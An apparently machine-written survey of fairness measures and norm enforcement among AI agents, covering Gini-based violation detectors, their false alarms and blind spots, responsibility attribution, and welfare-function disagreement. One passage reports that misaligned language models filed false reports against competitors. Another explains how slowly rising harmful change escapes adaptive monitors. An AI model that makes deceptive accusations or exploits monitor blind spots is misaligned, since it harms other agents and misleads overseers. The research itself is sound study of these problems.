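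The same calculation supports using inequality as an early warning. If a group starts out compliant, the coefficient rises most sharply when the first agent breaks the rule, so a detector with a baseline near 0 would respond at once. But if the supervisor does nothing and violations later spread from three agents to nine, the coefficient falls from 0.42 to 0.08, which would look like an improvement in conduct.

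A violation's effect on inequality also depends on how the system divides the pool. If one agent requests 60 units and nine request 10 each, the Gini coefficient is 0.30 when $c$ is 1, but only 0.05 when $c$ is 0.25. When $c$ is 0, everyone gets 10 units whatever they request, so the coefficient is 0. The agent requesting 60 units has broken the rule in all three cases. Lowering $c$ therefore makes allocations fairer but also makes an inequality alarm less able to detect greedy requests.

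An earlier and smaller study, *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), reported the final Gini coefficient for sixteen combinations of settings. All sixteen were between 0.001 and 0.162, although the groups fared very differently. Two combinations with 50 agents differed only in whether the system redistributed part of the resource. The average reward was 239.59 with redistribution and 4.28 without it, but the coefficients were 0.011 and 0.037, so an alarm based on inequality would hardly have distinguished the rich group from the very poor one.

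### What set off the alarms

In the larger study, hostile agents entered some runs at step 200 and made up 5 or 10 per cent of the group. The median delay between their arrival and the alarm was 71 steps, and the middle half of delays ranged from 39 to 177 steps. In the public-goods game, the median was 65 steps. The theoretical part of the paper still gives a median of 9 steps, from an earlier set of 360 runs.

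It is unclear how far these results concern inequality. Alqithami lists three typical statistics that the detector could track:

- the Gini coefficient of the agents' rewards at each step;
- the highest mutual information between any two agents' actions, meaning how much one agent's actions help to predict the other's;
- the length of the queue for a shared resource, minus the capacity it was designed for.

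Neither the account of the experiments nor the appendix states which of the three statistics raised the alarms. This matters because the statistics respond to different kinds of misconduct. If ten agents each requested 60 units from a pool of 100, the third statistic could detect the overload, but the Gini coefficient would stay at 0. Mutual information would also fail to detect the overload if the agents always requested the same amount, because actions that never vary carry no information about one another.

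The clearest case of an inequality alarm comes from the earlier set of 360 runs. Four agents out of 50 formed a cartel, each requesting more than 80 per cent of the pool at every step. The supervisor flagged the resulting jump in the Gini coefficient at step 137 and began to penalise the cartel at step 146. The members' average gain fell from 10.4 to 3.1 units per step, and the cartel broke up by about step 190. The coefficient is best suited to cases like this, with a few violators in a large group. This single example does not show how often the coefficient jumped when there was no cartel. In the smaller study, Alqithami reports that the framework recognised hoarding alliances by unusual communication or by sharp increases in what particular agents took. Both are signs of individual agents' behaviour and can be detected without measuring inequality across the population.

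A short delay is impressive only if the detector rarely gives false alarms, and Alqithami reports no false-alarm rates from the experiments. An alarm that went off at random in about 1 per cent of steps, regardless of what the agents did, would also have a median delay of 71 steps. The middle half of its delays would run from about 30 to 142 steps, which is not far from the reported range. The framework's alarms were not necessarily random, since the reported delays pool groups of different sizes and with different numbers of hostile agents. Comparing how often alarms went off before and after step 200 would show whether they were random.

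The false-alarm rate also affects how strongly an observer should suspect a violation after an alarm. Suppose one episode in ten contains a violation, and inequality rises enough to set off the alarm in 60 per cent of those episodes and in 20 per cent of the others. In a hundred episodes, the observer would get 6 correct alarms and 18 false ones. An alarm would then raise the probability of a violation from 10 to 25 per cent, which is enough to justify examining the agents' actions but too low to justify punishing anyone.

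### Thresholds and baselines that adapt

The framework does not keep the threshold fixed. After each step $t$, it moves the threshold up or down, depending on whether the alarm went off:

$$h \leftarrow h + t^{-0.6}\,(\text{alarm}_t - f)$$

Here $\text{alarm}_t$ is 1 if the alarm went off and 0 otherwise, and $f$ is the share of steps in which the designer will accept a false alarm. Each alarm raises the threshold and each quiet step lowers it slightly. Alqithami proves that the false-alarm rate settles at $f$ in the long run.

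This lets the designer control the number of false alarms, but it also makes them inevitable. In a group whose Gini coefficient never leaves its baseline, the running sum stays at 0 while the threshold keeps falling. Once the threshold drops below 0, the detector raises an alarm although nothing has changed. If $f$ were 0.05, the figure Alqithami suggests as a budget for all the norms together, a well-behaved group would set off about 50 alarms in 1,000 steps. In a group with constant violations, the update raises the threshold after correct alarms just as it does after false ones, until correct alarms become rare. Over a long run, the number of alarms is therefore a poor measure of the number of violations.

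Adapting the baseline causes another problem. Alqithami's smaller study proposes comparing current fairness indices with earlier ones, which makes sense when agents are still learning and their returns drift apart without any norm being broken. But *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor that adapts to legitimate change will also adapt to harmful change if the harmful change is slow enough.

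For example, suppose an agent gradually drives its neighbours away, so that the Gini coefficient climbs by 0.001 per step from 0.15. If the baseline is the average of the previous 20 steps, it lags about 0.01 behind. That is within the margin of 0.02, so the sum stays at 0 and the coefficient can double to 0.30 without an alarm. With the baseline fixed at 0.15, the alarm goes off after 39 steps, but it would also do so if the same rise came from one agent becoming more skilful, because the coefficient is the detector's only input.

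Watching each agent separately could help find the one responsible, but *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* warns that the same trade-off remains and that the number of tests grows with the number of agents. If each test wrongly flags an innocent agent 1 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, testing 50 innocent agents has about a 40 per cent chance of flagging at least one.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such detectors more modestly, treating an alarm as a sign that past experience may no longer be a reliable guide and leaving the choice of response to a separate step. This is appropriate because, when agents are still learning, an alarm may reflect a better harvesting technique or a change in the environment as easily as a norm violation.

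### Detectors tested on known violations

Measuring false alarms requires cases already labelled as violations or as innocent. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests a detector on 114 complete records of groups of agents, containing 1,709 calls. The detector examines each call for possible violations and must quote the rule and the evidence for each one. A simple program checks that the quotations appear in the record. The same model then reviews each suspected violation and rejects it if, for instance, the rule was optional or did not apply to that agent. The test counts how many innocent records the detector wrongly flags, a figure missing from Alqithami's results. The developers adjusted their evaluation method on half of the records, so only the other half was new to it.

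Ye and Steinhardt also used labelled violations, but both studies are about conduct rather than inequality. Zeng and Rudzicz's comparison concerns inequality but does not show how many individual games an alarm would have classified correctly.

### Whom to blame

Even when a rise in inequality does reflect a broken norm, it does not identify who broke it. A supervisor that always blamed the richest agent would be right in the harvest with exclusion but wrong in the harvest with unequal skill.

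The framework instead looks for causes in a record of events. It draws a link from one event to a later one when the first helps to predict the second. The responsibility of agent $i$ for an event $e$ is its share of all the chains of links that lead there, with longer chains counting for less:

$$\rho_i(e) = \frac{\sum_{p \in P_i(e)} 0.8^{|p|}}{\sum_j \sum_{p \in P_j(e)} 0.8^{|p|}}$$

$P_i(e)$ is the set of chains that start with an action by agent $i$ and end at $e$, and $|p|$ is the length of a chain. Suppose agent A has chains of length 1 and 3, and agent B has one of length 2. A's chains count for 0.8 + 0.512 and B's for 0.64, so A gets 67 per cent of the responsibility and B 33 per cent. After an alarm, the supervisor adds up each agent's scores over the last 25 steps and acts on the agents with the highest totals.

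When 10 per cent of the agents were hostile, the top-ranked agent was hostile 97 per cent of the time. Random picks would have been right about 10 per cent of the time, so this is strong evidence that the scores can find a hostile minority. However, the figure excludes cases in which the framework produced no score, and it comes from a setting that always contained hostile agents. The scores for an event add up to 1 by definition, so some agent ranks as most responsible even when the alarm is false. If all the agents break the rule equally, as in the collapse, the one that happens to rank first is blamed for what they all did.

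One agent's requests may also help to predict another's without having caused them. This can happen when both agents respond to the same shortage and one responds a step earlier.

To find out which parts of the framework mattered, Alqithami removed them one at a time. The table compares a version that only detected violations with the full framework in the resource-sharing game:

| Agents | Detection only: violation rate | Detection only: Gini | Full framework: violation rate | Full framework: Gini |
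|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.520 | 0.206 | 0.411 | 0.203 |
| 50 | 0.754 | 0.141 | 0.626 | 0.156 |
| 100 | 0.706 | 0.159 | 0.634 | 0.167 |

With 50 agents, detection alone left the violation rate at 0.754, the same as ordinary training, as expected when nobody acts on the alarms. Penalising the agents that the framework identified as responsible did not change the rate either, which is more surprising because Alqithami's main theorem is about such penalties. Nearly all the improvement came from patches, which are small additions to an agent's policy that block rule-breaking actions. Without attribution, the full framework did no better than detection alone, so it matters which agents the supervisor chooses.

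The success of the patches weakens the case for using inequality as the alarm, because a designer who knows which requests to block can count those requests directly. The hard limit, which relied on the same knowledge, prevented every violation without an alarm. Detection and attribution remain useful when a supervisor can't restrict every agent or wants to know which ones are hostile. However, the framework achieved less in larger groups. With no hostile agents, it reduced violations by 6.2 per cent in groups of 200 and 1.5 per cent in groups of 500.

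A supervisor without such a record could ask the agents who was responsible, but some have reasons to lie. In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, some models had become untrustworthy after training on bad advice or insecure code. These models filed many false reports against competitors in the marketing and chatbot environments, although nobody had taught them to. In the fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because over-harvesting leaves the reporter with fewer fish, whereas on social media removing any rival, honest or not, helps the reporter. When some agents were instructed to win at all costs, false reports became common in the fishery too. If every report led to removal, the fishery collapsed within three rounds because most of the agents were gone.

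Ye and Steinhardt tested a rule that punishes false accusers by removing the reporter whenever a check rejects its report. With the untrustworthy models in the chatbot environment, it did worse than removing agents at random. The rule treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie, so it also removes innocent agents that were trying to help.

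## What happens when agents enforce different welfare functions

An agent can also accuse or punish a neighbour in good faith when the two disagree about what the neighbour should have done. A welfare function ranks outcomes, so an agent that enforces one sees any move away from the outcome it ranks highest as cheating. In the four harvests, an agent that enforced maximin would punish the excluder. An agent that enforced total welfare would defend the excluder, since exclusion yields the most apples, and would punish an excluded agent for returning to the trees.

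Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when agents could all gain by cooperating but hold different principles for choosing how to cooperate. They have in mind companies that train their agents separately and deploy them without first agreeing on a standard.

### Three answers to one game

In the game of B and S, the two players get nothing unless they make the same choice. They could always play B, always play S, or watch the same coin toss and play B on heads and S on tails.

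| Agreement | Average returns | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Always S | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 3 and 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

The sum favours always playing B, maximin favours always playing S, and the product favours the coin toss. Stastny and colleagues call a game like this a bargaining problem, meaning that it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria and the players prefer different ones.

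Welfare functions rule out some demands. Suppose two players could agree on payoffs of either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11. The second agreement gives the second player one more point, but it has a lower sum, a lower minimum and more inequality. No impartial welfare function, meaning one that treats the players alike, would favour it. A player who insisted on it would be bargaining in its own interest and could not justify the demand on principle.

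Agents can clash even if they use the same formula. Two agents that both maximise the sum would disagree about B and S if one counted the second player's points four times as heavily.

### Why symmetric games hide the disagreement

Most research on cooperation uses games in which this problem can't arise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, which is the best outcome by sum, minimum and product, so agents trained on any of these measures will recognise the same act as defection.

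In some symmetric games, the players prefer different agreements. In a symmetric version of the game of B and S, the players get 3 and 2 if both choose B, and 2 and 3 if both choose S. Tossing a coin to choose between these agreements gives each player 2.5 on average, which keeps the sum the same and raises both the minimum and the product. Stastny and colleagues argue that every impartial welfare function recommends the toss, provided both players can see the result. A designer who tested agents only in symmetric games could therefore wrongly conclude that they shared a welfare function.

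### Training agents on different standards

Stastny and colleagues compared two games that have one obvious form of cooperation with two that have several:

| Game | Can an agent gain by defecting? | Do impartial standards conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coins | Yes | No |
| Repeated game of B and S | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coins | Yes | Yes |

In Asymmetric Coins, two coins appear at a time. The players must step on a "cooperation coin" together to collect it, and only the player of the matching colour can collect a "disagreement coin". The players' total reward is highest if they always take the cooperation coin, but this benefits one player more than the other. Under a welfare function that also gives weight to equality, the disadvantaged player may occasionally take a disagreement coin.

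Some agents used a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat that can enforce any welfare function the designer chooses. Stastny and colleagues trained them either on the sum of the two returns or on an inequality-averse function:

$$w^{\text{IA}} = V_1 + V_2 - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,|e_1 - e_2|\,\right]$$

$V_1$ and $V_2$ are the players' expected returns, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are running scores that give older rewards less weight, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for a gap between $e_1$ and $e_2$. Other agents used LOLA, an algorithm that accounts for how an agent's behaviour will change what its partner learns. LOLA has no explicit welfare function, but in the game of B and S, separate training runs settled on different agreements.

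Scoring the pairs by any single welfare function would have taken sides. Stastny and colleagues therefore scored each pair by whichever standard made it look best:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{w}\ \frac{w(\pi) - w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'} w(\pi') - w(\pi^d)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the pair's policies and $\pi^d$ is a failure to cooperate. If the two standards were the sum and the minimum, always playing B would score 5/5 = 1 and always playing S would score 2/2 = 1. If the two players' choices never matched, the pair would score 0. A low score means the pair did badly by every standard considered.

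In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, agents that had trained separately typically cooperated when they met. In the two asymmetric games, they did slightly worse than agents that had trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if they did not. The next table gives the scores for the tit-for-tat agents in Asymmetric Coins, including flexible agents that accept both standards:

| First agent's standard | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequality-averse | Second agent: both |
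|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

A mismatch is very harmful when the advantaged player enforces the sum and its partner is inequality-averse (0.12), but harmless when the roles are reversed (0.92). In the first case, the advantaged player probably punishes its partner for taking disagreement coins that the partner's own standard allows. In the second, the advantaged player would tolerate this, but its partner follows the sum and never takes those coins, so there is nothing to punish. On this reading, disagreement does most harm when each agent holds the standard that favours itself, which is also the standard it has most reason to choose.

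Agents fail in different ways in the two asymmetric games. In Asymmetric Coins, agents classified some of their partner's actions as defection and punished them, although the partner was following an impartial standard. Better observation would not prevent this false alarm, because the agent sees correctly what its partner did. In the game of B and S, the agents kept choosing differently, but none punished another. A player that chooses S against B gets 0 instead of 1, so it gains nothing that a tit-for-tat agent would count as cheating.

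Stastny and colleagues discarded some runs, including those in which agents trained on the sum learned to play S. Their experiments therefore show what happens once two agents hold different standards, but not how often training on different welfare functions leads to a clash. With LOLA in Asymmetric Coins, nearly all the policies tended towards equality, and pairs classified as having different standards did only slightly worse than other pairs.

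### Checking the partner's standard before punishing

The remedy that Stastny and colleagues propose is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow different norms depending on what the agent has observed. They give the agent a list of acceptable welfare functions and a procedure:

1. Begin by following one function on the list.
2. If the partner turns out to be following a different welfare function, pick again at random from the list.
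3. If the partner is defecting, punish it.

In Asymmetric Coins, accepting both standards recovered most of the loss. The worst pairing's score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first agent accepted both, and to 0.69 when only the second did. If the list has two functions and the partner never changes, each new pick has an even chance of matching, so the agent needs two picks on average. With ten functions, it would need ten. Stastny and colleagues suggest favouring the functions that the partner is most likely to hold.

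The procedure fails if the two lists have no function in common. It also assumes that both agents know each other's rewards and share a correct model of the environment. Two agents that agree on maximin could still accuse each other of over-harvesting if they had different beliefs about how fast apples regrow, and changing their lists of welfare functions would not resolve that dispute.

A supervisor could take the same approach and treat an act as a violation only if no acceptable standard recommends it. Each additional standard would prevent some false alarms but also give cheats another excuse. In the game of B and S, a first player that insists on B may be maximising the sum or may just want the 4 points. Swapping the players' roles would help to distinguish these motives. In the second player's position, an agent that cares about the sum would still choose B and accept 1 point, while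 a selfish one would insist on S.

### The cost of flexibility

A partner can exploit an agent that accepts several standards by accepting only one. The table shows the average returns in the game of B and S, leaving out the rounds that agents lose while settling on an agreement and assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either:

| | Second player accepts either | Second player insists on S |
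|---|---|---|
| **First player accepts either** | 3 and 1.5 | 2 and 2 |
| **First player insists on B** | 4 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Each player does better by insisting on its preferred welfare function if the other is flexible, but if both insist, neither gets anything. So choosing how flexible to be is also a bargaining problem. Stastny and colleagues allow for higher-order norms, which are rules for resolving disagreements about norms, but agents could disagree about those too.

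They also prove that no design can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the first player's policy belongs to an equilibrium in which both always play B, and the second player's belongs to one in which both always play S. The first player can't average more than 2 against a partner that enforces S. If it could, it would gain by deviating from S, so always playing S would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, the second player can't average more than 1 against a partner that enforces B. They therefore get at most 2 and 1, and agreeing on either equilibrium would make one of them better off without hurting the other. An agent that does better than this against many kinds of partner must be prepared to give way, and a partner that can predict this can exploit it.

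### People with competing standards

People face the same conflict when some members of a group benefit more than others from a shared project. In *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2015) had groups contribute money to a public good. Members could talk at intervals and pay one another rewards. When everyone benefited equally, every group reached the highest possible total. When some members benefited more, the highest total also meant the most unequal earnings, and only 4 of 17 groups reached it.

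Yet 16 of those 17 groups agreed on a rule and kept to it. Most put equality first or compromised between equality and total earnings. An observer who compared their earnings with the best achievable total would have suspected free riding, but the members were following a norm that the observer did not share.

Disagreement can do more damage when people are able to punish one another. *Normative conflict and feuds* (2012) found that punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation when group members benefited unequally, and that the resulting feuds cancelled out the gains from cooperation. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) asked people how much each member ought to contribute, then sorted them into groups that agreed or disagreed. Their paper, *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*, reports that groups still cooperated when their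 members disagreed.

### Which standards language models follow

Developers already train agents on different welfare functions. Xu and colleagues describe the sum as the dominant approach to cooperation, but trained their own Clean Up agents on the sum of logarithms. Language models usually have no explicit welfare function, so researchers infer the models' standards from their choices.

For *Fair Like Us?*, researchers gave models the same questions that 150 people had answered. Each question described ten items shared among four pirates, one of them the respondent. Some questions asked whether the respondent's share was acceptable, and others whether the respondent wanted to swap with another pirate. Keeping the share counted as accepting it. The table shows how often respondents accepted three kinds of division:

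| Respondent | Envy-free | Proportional | Envy-free up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100% | 47% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 41% | 20% |

In the last column, the respondent always envied somebody, although removing one item from the other share would have ended it. Models and people ranked the three kinds of division in the same order but differed in which ones they accepted. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, rejected nearly every share in the last column, while people accepted about two in five. Overall, the main models gave the same answer as the matching person 55 to 67 per cent of the time. People often disagreed with one another too, so no model could have matched them all.

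A strict standard is a problem because an envy-free division of indivisible items often does not exist. Two agents that each insist on one may reject every possible deal, including deals that their users would have accepted. The models made swaps that helped both sides in at least 80 per cent of the cases where one was available, compared with 48 per cent for people. But people made swaps that left them worse off and helped another pirate 17 per cent of the time, while most of the models never did.

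Models seem to apply another standard when they divide goods among others. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, asked three models, now old, to allocate goods "fairly" without defining the word. They measured how close each division came to the highest possible total and to envy-freeness up to one good:

| Method | Share of the highest total | Closeness to envy-freeness up to one good |
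|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Maximising the product | 86% | 100% |

The 35 per cent for GPT-4o means that, on average, the most envious person valued their own share at about a third of someone else's, even with one item removed from that other share. When a division could not do well on both measures, the models chose the higher total, so asking them for a fair division was close to asking for the largest total.

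The same model can apply different fairness standards depending on the form of the task. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely produced the most equal division when they had to construct one themselves, but consistently chose it from a menu. A company that tested its agent with multiple-choice questions could be wrong about which standard the agent would follow in a negotiation.

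Models also differ in how equally they distribute tasks. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks to 12 recipients of unequal ability. They treated tasks as work opportunities, so an equal distribution counted as fair, and measured efficiency by the successes for a given cost. The Gini coefficient of the tasks ranged from 0.36 for Kimi-K2 to 0.59 for GPT-5-High.

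Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models lean utilitarian, but their figures fit that description poorly. GPT-5-High was the most unequal allocator and the second least efficient. A simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best records scored 122 on efficiency, while no model scored above 70. Some of the inequality may therefore reflect poor allocation, which an observer could easily mistake for a moral standard.

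Different models can cooperate better than copies of the same model. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compares the two kinds of pairing in negotiations. When the agents' goals conflicted strongly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 80 per cent joint efficiency, compared with 64 per cent for two copies of Sonnet and 68 per cent for two of GPT-5 Mini. The mixed pair's advantage shrank as the goals became more compatible.

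Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, had two agents negotiate over beds, drugs and nursing time for eight hospital patients. One agent had documents setting out an ethical framework, such as Rawls's or utilitarianism. The other had no framework or had instructions to favour certain demographic groups. After three rounds, their joint allocation could meet fairness criteria that neither agent would have met alone, although the agents with a framework did not consistently follow it. The result is encouraging about correcting prejudice. But because neither type of partner was committed to a rival impartial standard, the study did not test the kind of dispute that Stastny and colleagues found between agents that were each trying to be fair.
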